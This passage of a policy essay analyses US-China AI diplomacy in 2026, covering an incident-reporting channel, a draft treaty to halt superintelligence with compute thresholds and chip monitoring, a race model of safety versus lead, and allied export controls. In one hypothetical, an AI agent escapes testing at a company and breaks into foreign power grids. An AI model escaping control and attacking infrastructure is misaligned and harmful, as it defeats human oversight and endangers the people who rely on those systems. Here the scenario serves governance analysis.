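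The reporter was right that the text does not cover ethics or access for poorer countries. But China lost little by accepting it, because it can pursue those aims at the UN and in its own organisation.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

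The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, but it records no reply from Trump. Their positions may be closer than the headlines suggest, since Trump objected to global regulation and Xi asked for coordination between two countries. But in September Trump had also been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

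The most specific result of the meeting is known only from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) is narrower in one respect, since Bessent said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

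Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no joint pledge on military AI. Official summaries leave out a great deal, so this does not prove that Bessent overstated the result. Still, a commitment announced by only one party is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

The understanding on military AI is also much vaguer than the one on nuclear weapons. Using a nuclear weapon is a rare decision, and governments have set procedures for making it. A "major military action" could be an invasion or a single missile strike, and an officer who spends an hour approving 500 targets chosen by software is "involved" in some sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

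Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could strain the relationship.

### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese news outlet Caixin ran a column by Abiri with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. If the caption was up to date, the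 summit had not counted as the November round, which had yet to be held.

The incident channel was probably not working by mid-November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

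Chinese officials seem to have known how much was missing. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very tight in September and that both countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The commentary sets out what they would need to decide:

- what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
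- which incidents each side must report, and how quickly
- what information they must share
- what happens if one side fails to report

Without answers to these questions, the channel is little more than a promise to get in touch.

### What an incident channel can do

Even so, a channel like this can be useful to governments that distrust each other. Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American company escapes and starts breaking into the computers of Chinese power companies. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might well think it was deliberate. A quick message from Washington, listing the agent's methods and the addresses it was using, would help them stop it. They could check those details against their own records, so they wouldn't have to take the message on trust. The United States would have good reason to send it, to avoid Chinese retaliation.

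The two governments don't need common rules on AI for this to work. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they agreed on very little else. Yuyuan Tantian adds that, over time, reports would also build up a record of cases from which both countries could learn how the risks develop.

A government can only report incidents that it knows about and is willing to reveal. It may hide an accident in a secret programme, and it may never hear about one at a company that has no duty to report. China's regulations already require some incident reporting, as RAND has pointed out, so American officials may learn of accidents later than Chinese officials do.

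The receiving government also cannot tell from a message sent through the channel whether an incident was an accident or an attack that the sender describes as one. In the example above, the details would help the Chinese power companies either way, but Chinese officials would have only the US government's word that nobody had launched the agent on purpose. The channel also depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

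Neither version of the September agreement requires the United States or China to warn other countries. If the same agent attacked power companies in India, neither government would have to tell India. The channel is also used only after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Abiri proposes in a column that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would shift the dialogue towards preventing accidents, and it would be the first agenda item to involve requirements for companies. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a modest step in that direction, at least for tests that are safe to share.

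### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a far more demanding agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the full text of a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would halt progress towards AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades.

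They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller will find the treaty's drawbacks hard to justify, although a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse of powerful systems.

**Limits on training.** 

The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP, and sets two thresholds.

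| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and the coalition monitors it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much training compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much, so the treaty would have prohibited training either one. People could keep using models that already existed. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute each year.

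**Monitoring of chips.** 

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what people use them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

A rough calculation shows how this cap relates to the thresholds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore skip the approval process fairly easily, but would need years to complete a prohibited run.

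Inspectors at the monitored facilities would first have to determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have continuous physical access in the early years, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. These mechanisms would reduce the number of inspections and allow more uses.

**Verification by each side.** 

The draft assumes that the two powers will not trust each other, or an international agency, to report honestly, so it protects each country's right to gather its own evidence alongside the work of a shared technical body. Their intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use, and either side could call for an inspection of a suspicious site. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each relied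 on their own surveillance, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This is probably its weakest part in practice, since a few people with laptops can work on a training method. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. An engineer in China who exposed a secret government project would take an enormous personal risk, so whistleblowing may work better in the United States.

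**The Executive Council.** 

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. It could later admit other states that are powerful or have leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that its members can change the rules quickly, for example by lowering a threshold after an advance in training methods.

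### Where the treaty needs other states

In the draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Including China would therefore gain about four times as much time, but a halt meant to last decades would need almost every country to join.

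They expect most states to join once the two leading powers have done so. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and the materials for making them. The coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary.

Monitoring new chips would depend on the Netherlands and Japan helping to track chipmaking machines, and on Taiwan letting the coalition count the chips leaving its factories.

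Taiwan would be a very difficult case. China regards the island as its own territory and would object to its signing a treaty as a state, while Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the factories it depends on. Taiwan might accept American inspectors, but China would then have to rely on American reports for the most important part of the chip count, which the draft's separate verification is meant to avoid.

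The roughly 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China would also need inspectors, for example at the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

### Cheating, exclusion and who really governs AI

**Cheating.** 

One side might cheat. By the same rough calculation, a thousand H100s could exceed the upper threshold in about 23 days. Smugglers have already moved the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of these chips into China, so inspectors could not be confident of finding every group of a thousand.

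The low threshold is a partial answer. A single prohibited run of that size would produce a model about as capable as the better models of early 2025, or somewhat more capable with newer methods. The same chips would need more than 60 years to do a run a thousand times larger. A government that wanted to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement would have to hide a far larger installation and power supply, and the other side's satellites and spies would have a fair chance of spotting them.

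This safety margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the treaty's security increasingly depends on the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make their proposal less effective, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They think these drawbacks are smaller than the risk of continuing the race, whereas some supporters of export controls would rather build a larger lead before negotiating.

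**Exclusion.** 

American allies and middle powers would have other complaints, because two governments would be making rules for everyone's data centres. The Dutch and the Emiratis already object when Washington alone makes such rules for chips. China may not publicly support such an arrangement either. Its foreign ministry insists on the UN's role, and Yuyuan Tantian wants the talks to let more countries be heard.

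The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly supports both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting, and nearly every state eventually joined. The countries without nuclear weapons got promises in return, including help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

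If Scher and colleagues are right that a single uncontrolled system could be fatal, a treaty on superintelligence could tolerate fewer exceptions. That is an argument for offering other countries a real share in decisions early, even if doing so slows the process. The draft allows the council to grow but lets the two founders decide when.

**The two-country frame.** 

One could also argue that focusing on the two countries misrepresents how AI is governed. Many of the rules companies follow come from elsewhere, such as the EU or the companies themselves. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who expects federal cooperation to be slow and thinks California could go first in building trust with China. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss duties that apply before release, but these would fall on individual developers, and domestic regulators would have to enforce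 them.

This objection is correct for many of AI's harms. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would do nothing for a French job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm. The objection is much less convincing for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips, most of them under the authority of two national governments. California can regulate the companies based there and may well learn from Chinese officials, but the US Constitution bars it from making treaties and it has no control over chip exports.

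## How coordination among allies changes a race with outsiders

Allied coordination on AI also affects countries outside the bloc. If China responds by working faster or taking fewer precautions, the allies could end up less safe than before, even if every member keeps its promises. But if the bloc mainly stops its own companies from racing one another, everyone could be safer, including people in China.

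### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response, even if neither side wants a conflict. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Suppose allies stop selling advanced chips to China so that its armed forces cannot use them. Chinese planners see their forces falling behind, so they invest in domestic chips and restrict exports of minerals that allied factories need. The allies take this as proof that they were right to worry, and tighten their controls.

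Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. AI meets the second condition poorly, because a system that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that access to the company's Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst wrote in response to the same model that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

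The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of ignoring the security dilemma and making an arms race more likely by emphasising hostility towards China. This criticism works best if Chinese leaders mainly want to be secure. Anthropic describes a government that already uses AI for censorship and repression, and that is highly motivated to lead in the technology. If ambition matters more than fear in Beijing, allied restraint would achieve less than the essay hopes. A government can of course be both ambitious and frightened. (Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain commercially from the controls it recommends.)

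### A model of the race

The security dilemma predicts that the other side will respond, but not how much the response will matter. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model that helps with this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team has three properties:

- *Capability* (c) is how good the team is at building AI.
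- *Safety effort* (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. If the team wins, s is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much the team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. At an enmity of 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

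Each team's score is its capability minus its safety effort (c − s), and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by skipping them.

In one version of the model, every team knows how capable the others are. This is roughly the situation today, since companies release AI models and outsiders test them, although Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

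Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a capability gap of Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which gives the runner-up 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can cut corners and win. To do so, its safety must be lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ, so its expected payoff is just under s − Δ.

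The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but write out fewer of the steps.

The enmity in this formula is the runner-up's. The leader's own enmity does not affect the result, because another team's temptation to overtake the leader limits how safe the leader will be. So a government that wants its own companies to be careful has a selfish reason to care how much its rival fears losing.

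The number of teams matters too. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the top two shrinks as more teams join. When that maximum equals the enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, along with building trust between nations to reduce enmity. They do not consider how the teams left out of a merger would react.

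They also find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, including their own. This is a mild argument against having allied institutes test and compare models, although secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Two allies and a rival

In the original model, every team has the same enmity towards every other. An example with allies needs different levels of enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues mention as a possible refinement. When several teams are behind the leader, it has to keep each of them from cutting corners on safety, so its own safety level is the lowest value of Δ / e among them.

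In an example with invented numbers, two allied teams have capabilities of 1.00 and 0.95, and a rival has 0.70. The second ally does not much mind the first one winning, so its enmity is 0.4, while the rival's is 0.8.

| Situation | Who limits the leader | Leader's gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies compete | Second ally | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Allies merge | Rival | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
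| Merger makes the rival more hostile | Rival | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Merger also spurs the rival to catch up | Rival | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Allies merge and reach an agreement with the rival | Rival | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Allies compete but reach an agreement with the rival | Second ally | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 |

When the allies compete, the rival makes no difference, because the leader's score is 0.875 and the rival could not get above 0.70 even if it took no precautions. The two allies make each other unsafe by competing, and a merger triples the leader's safety by ending that competition.

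The allies could achieve the same effect without merging by adopting a common safety standard that the second ally could not break. Such a standard would not deny the rival anything.

Extra hostility from the rival has a surprisingly small effect in this example. Raising its enmity to the maximum of 1.0 cuts the leader's safety from 0.375 to 0.30, which is still more than double the figure without a merger. Hostility alone would cancel the merger's benefit only at an enmity of 2.4, a level at which the rival would prefer a disaster to losing. But at an enmity of 1.0, the merger backfires if the rival also gets within 0.125 of the leader.

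An agreement that reduces the rival's enmity to 0.3 makes the merged team completely safe. Without the merger, the same agreement achieves nothing, because the second ally is still close behind. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might likewise achieve little if American companies kept racing each other. An agreement also achieves less if it comes late. If the rival had already closed the gap to 0.10, the same cut in enmity would give the merged team a safety of only 0.33.

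Chip controls also do fairly well in the model, provided they work. If controls widened the merged team's lead from 0.30 to 0.50 and raised the rival's enmity to 1.0, safety would rise from 0.375 to 0.50. More generally, until safety reaches its maximum, a measure improves safety if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases the rival's enmity.

### What the race model leaves out

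Nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on one scale, so the formula cannot produce a real forecast. It is useful because it shows which changes have opposing effects.

The leader in the model uses all of its lead for safety because it understands the risk and fears a disaster. A real company might underestimate the danger, or use a larger lead to earn more money. If the company would behave the same way regardless of the size of its lead, widening the lead does not improve safety.

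The modeled race also ends once, with one winner, and the losing teams' precautions do not matter. In reality, several developers release AI models every few months, and a company in second place can do harm. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

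Followers in the model cannot copy the leader or attack it. The example assumes that a rival would catch up after a merger, but the model does not explain why. Determining how strongly China responds to allied coordination requires evidence.

### The lead as a time budget

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that AI development in democracies can slow only by as many months as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. If it slows by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

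If Chinese developers keep their pace, American developers with a seven-month lead could stop for seven months, work at half speed for 14, or work at 80% of their normal speed for 35 before China draws level. Each option delays their progress by seven months in total, so slowing down spreads the delay over a longer period than stopping but does not increase it.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would "greatly reduce" the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safe. The current lead is too short for a delay of that length. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to secure by 2028 would be roughly long enough, which is a good reason to build a larger lead before using any of it to slow down. But Amodei also writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026,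 as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If that continues, dangerous systems could arrive before the lead has grown that large.

A single company cannot use the national lead to pause. If one American developer stops for seven months, other American developers will overtake it long before Chinese developers do. This is the situation in the first row of the table, with the close competitor on the same side. Amodei's plan therefore includes limits agreed among companies in democratic countries. Some of these limits would need government help because of legal obstacles.

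### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead changed several times during 2026. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

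In the UK-US study that found the same model far behind at hacking, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could still do harm despite being well behind.

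In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. Even if the state newspaper's figure is right, a percentage gap on a benchmark doesn't show how many months Chinese models are behind. By late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

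A general lead of four to nine months is consistent with most of these figures, including Mozilla's estimate of four months for downloadable models and Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023. The estimate of a couple of weeks seems too low except on the tasks where Kimi K3 did best. A government planning a slowdown would be wise to plan for the lower end of the range, because if it overestimated its lead and slowed down for too long, it could not get the lead back.

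Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules to gain a lead, because leads disappear within months. That is a good argument against deregulation, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone, since such a short lead also leaves very little time for delay.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think planners should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. If American progress stopped, some of that second part would dry up too. Suppose Chinese developers lost 30% of their speed as a result. A seven-month lead would then pay for a ten-month pause.

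There is some indirect evidence that American inputs matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. Based on Epoch AI's country shares, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which would give it a lead of roughly 10 to 20 months. The measured lead is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference somehow, although better training methods of their own could explain part of it.

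### How China responded to chip controls

China has responded to allied export controls with its own. The United States began its chip controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted rules for chipmaking machines in 2023. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

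The largest exchange came in autumn 2025. The United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

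The timing strongly suggests that the mineral controls were related to allied policy, though tariffs were part of the same dispute. The controls also gave the allies a new reason to coordinate. The founders of Pax Silica, who want to depend less on Chinese minerals, met two months after the rare-earth announcement. Each side could describe all its steps as defensive.

China's spending on chips is weaker evidence. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases put together. A third phase was probably due anyway, since the first two started in 2014 and 2019, although it looks like a response to export controls. Anthropic notes that the fund and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan both began years before the controls.

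The controls may have mattered more by changing what Chinese companies wanted to buy. While these companies could get Nvidia's chips, they had little commercial reason to buy weaker domestic ones, so losing access gave Huawei customers that no subsidy could have guaranteed. So far this has not closed the hardware gap. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output of AI compute, relative to Nvidia's, will halve to 2% in 2027.

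Chinese developers have had more success getting around the controls. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that American models' output is being used in increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models, as China tries to offset the tighter limits on chips. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance also train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because US law covers chip sales but not remote access to chips.

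China therefore reacted and regained part of what the controls had taken away. The controls have not backfired as the fourth row of the table describes, since American models have stayed at least four months ahead on Epoch AI's index. Nobody can observe how large the lead would be without the controls, so their net effect remains uncertain.

### Whether alliances prevent wars or lead to them

Political scientists have studied a similar question about military alliances. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds 2003) examined disputes between 1816 and 1944 and found that states were less likely to face a military challenge when allies had promised to defend them. They were more likely to face one when the challenger's allies had promised to join an attack, or when outside powers had promised to stay out.

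In *Defense Pacts*, Johnson and Leeds (2011) found a similar deterrent effect in data up to 2001. They also found no sign that defense pacts made their members more likely to attack others.

In *Do Alliances Really Deter?*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) compared the periods before and after states formed alliances. They found instead that new alliances tended to raise the probability of war before the nuclear era, and that the effect since then has been less clear.

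Part of the disagreement is about cause and effect. States often form alliances because they already expect trouble, so a war that follows an alliance may have been coming anyway. Comparing the years before and after an alliance does not fully solve this problem, because the states may have formed the alliance just as they began to expect trouble.

These results apply only loosely to AI. A defence pact deters an attacker who believes that several armies will fight back, and none of the allied AI arrangements contains such a promise. Leeds's finding that the effect depends on what the allies promise is a better guide. An agreement to help one another after a cyberattack would resemble a defence pact, since it would harm an outsider only if the outsider attacked. Export controls harm the outsider immediately, whatever it does, so there is less reason to expect them to deter anything.

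### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

Researchers have no past race to build superhuman AI to study, so some have run simulations. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

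Players formed blocs along national lines without being told to. The players running the Chinese government and the Chinese company typically spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. American companies also tended to side with their government, though they deceived it more often.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for compute led China to use force against Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Military conflict never improved the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about such attacks over the years, because a state that is falling behind may see its opponent's success as a threat to its existence.

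Bauschard raises the same possibility outside the game, citing a 2025 report from FP Analytics. A large American lead could look to Chinese leaders like "a closing window". If they believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, they might act against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became permanent.

The games also cast doubt on the careful leader in the race model. Facilitators almost always asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety reasons. No team ever did, although many players knew about AI risk and some worked on it.

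Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party then secretly broke it. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on serious verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that each side often needs a guarantee that it can keep its own political system if the other develops the most advanced AI first. In the race model, such a guarantee would reduce enmity, because losing the race would be less harmful.

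These findings are thin evidence for predicting what governments will do. They rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, and many players were more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones. A team that attacks on the last turn also doesn't have to live with the damage, because the game ends.

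None of the main teams played an allied government such as Japan or the Netherlands. The games show how a government and its companies behave as a bloc, but not whether adding allies would change the likelihood of an attack.

### When an allied bloc makes the race safer

Allied coordination is most likely to ease the race when it stops allied developers from undercutting one another. American companies are generally closer in capability to one another than to the best Chinese company, so they have the most to gain from common limits on unsafe development. Such limits do not deprive China of anything. They become risky for the allies only if the resulting delay uses up their lead, so a bloc needs an honest estimate of that lead.

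Coordination to deny China chips is more of a gamble. It can work if it widens the lead considerably, China has few ways round it, and the leading companies use the extra time for safety. The hardware figures suggest that it widens the lead considerably, but distillation and rented data centres give China ways round the restrictions. As for safety, nothing in the allied supply-chain agreements requires companies to slow down.

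Denial is most dangerous when China expects to lose permanently and still has the means to retaliate. The allies could reduce that danger by stating what they would do with a decisive lead and what China would have to do for them to lift the controls. A promise to respect China's political autonomy would be hard to make credible, and many people in democracies would dislike it. But without an assurance of this kind, Chinese leaders have to plan for the worst use of allied power.

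Anthropic expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage, but the Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. A government that is well behind may refuse limits that would keep it there. The allies might therefore make more progress by offering China a share of the benefits, or a say in the rules, while they are still ahead.

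## Whether a coalition of democracies can grow to include everyone

Some supporters of allied coordination see it as the first stage of a universal arrangement. Democracies would form a coalition and admit other countries as they accept its rules. If this worked, the choice between an allied bloc and a universal arrangement would mostly be about timing. But the coalition would remain a bloc if it stopped growing before admitting China, no matter how many other countries had joined.

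### The June 2026 proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a global coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also align their safety rules, use AI to defend one another and spread AI's benefits, for example by approving new medicines jointly. Amodei wants the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside to grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world has joined.

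The safety rules would extend what Amodei proposes for the United States. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. A coalition with these rules would require much more of its members than the G7 code or Pax Silica does.

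Starting with allies has practical advantages. The United States and its partners make most of the equipment that other countries want, so they have something to offer. Some of them already exchange intelligence, which makes it easier to share details of a dangerous model. Amodei's main reason, though, is military. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, so he wants democracies to be ahead even if no other country joins.

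The entry gate has two parts. One is about how a country develops AI, and the other is about how it governs. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. Amodei also says that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Brazil could probably satisfy both by amending a few laws. China's government relies on AI for censorship and surveillance, and would see the same condition as a demand to change how it rules. (The United States would have work to do as well, since its agencies can still buy personal data in bulk, a loophole that Amodei wants to close.)

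### An allied project with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a system in which a country's access to advanced chips depends only on how it regulates AI. An international agency would check each state's rules for frontier developers, and states without its certificate could not import the chips. A one-party state could qualify without holding an election. The threat of an import ban would also be fairly credible, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

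Belfield combines this with a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and less adversarial than one run by technology companies or a single nation. It would also stop its members from racing one another, which was the main benefit of a merger in the race model.

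In Belfield's five-phase plan, the allies agree on a pilot, run it, scale it up, bring in the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. This order is sensible for building the project, but it means China would be negotiating with a group that had just combined nearly all of its competitors. China would also have had years to respond before anyone made it an offer.

Belfield thinks these institutions could take years or decades to build, and assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more compute. If better methods made large clusters unnecessary, chips would lose much of their value as a reward.

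### Separate steps for democracies and for China

By September, Amodei had stopped relying on a single growing coalition. His plan for slowing frontier development has three steps. The first puts independent evaluators inside AI companies. In the second, "Democratic Coordination", companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, "Global Coordination", the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments where possible, with serious attention to verification.

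These steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so talks with Beijing could begin before the companies had agreed on anything. China would only have to keep to what the two sides negotiated, without joining the coalition or meeting its conditions on repression. The coalition's growth therefore matters less, because a separate agreement could cover the country least likely to join.

Amodei expects little from such talks at first. In a television interview that month, he granted only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons (as reported in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz 2026). Shultz, who thinks Amodei is inflaming tensions, calls this a bare-bones concession. Such a treaty would still be more specific than anything in the September agreement between the two governments.

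*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the third step more narrowly. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomes the new incident channel, but most of the essay is about American law. Its five principles are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills on chip exports, including the MATCH Act. It is therefore unclear what China would gain by agreeing, since access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer.

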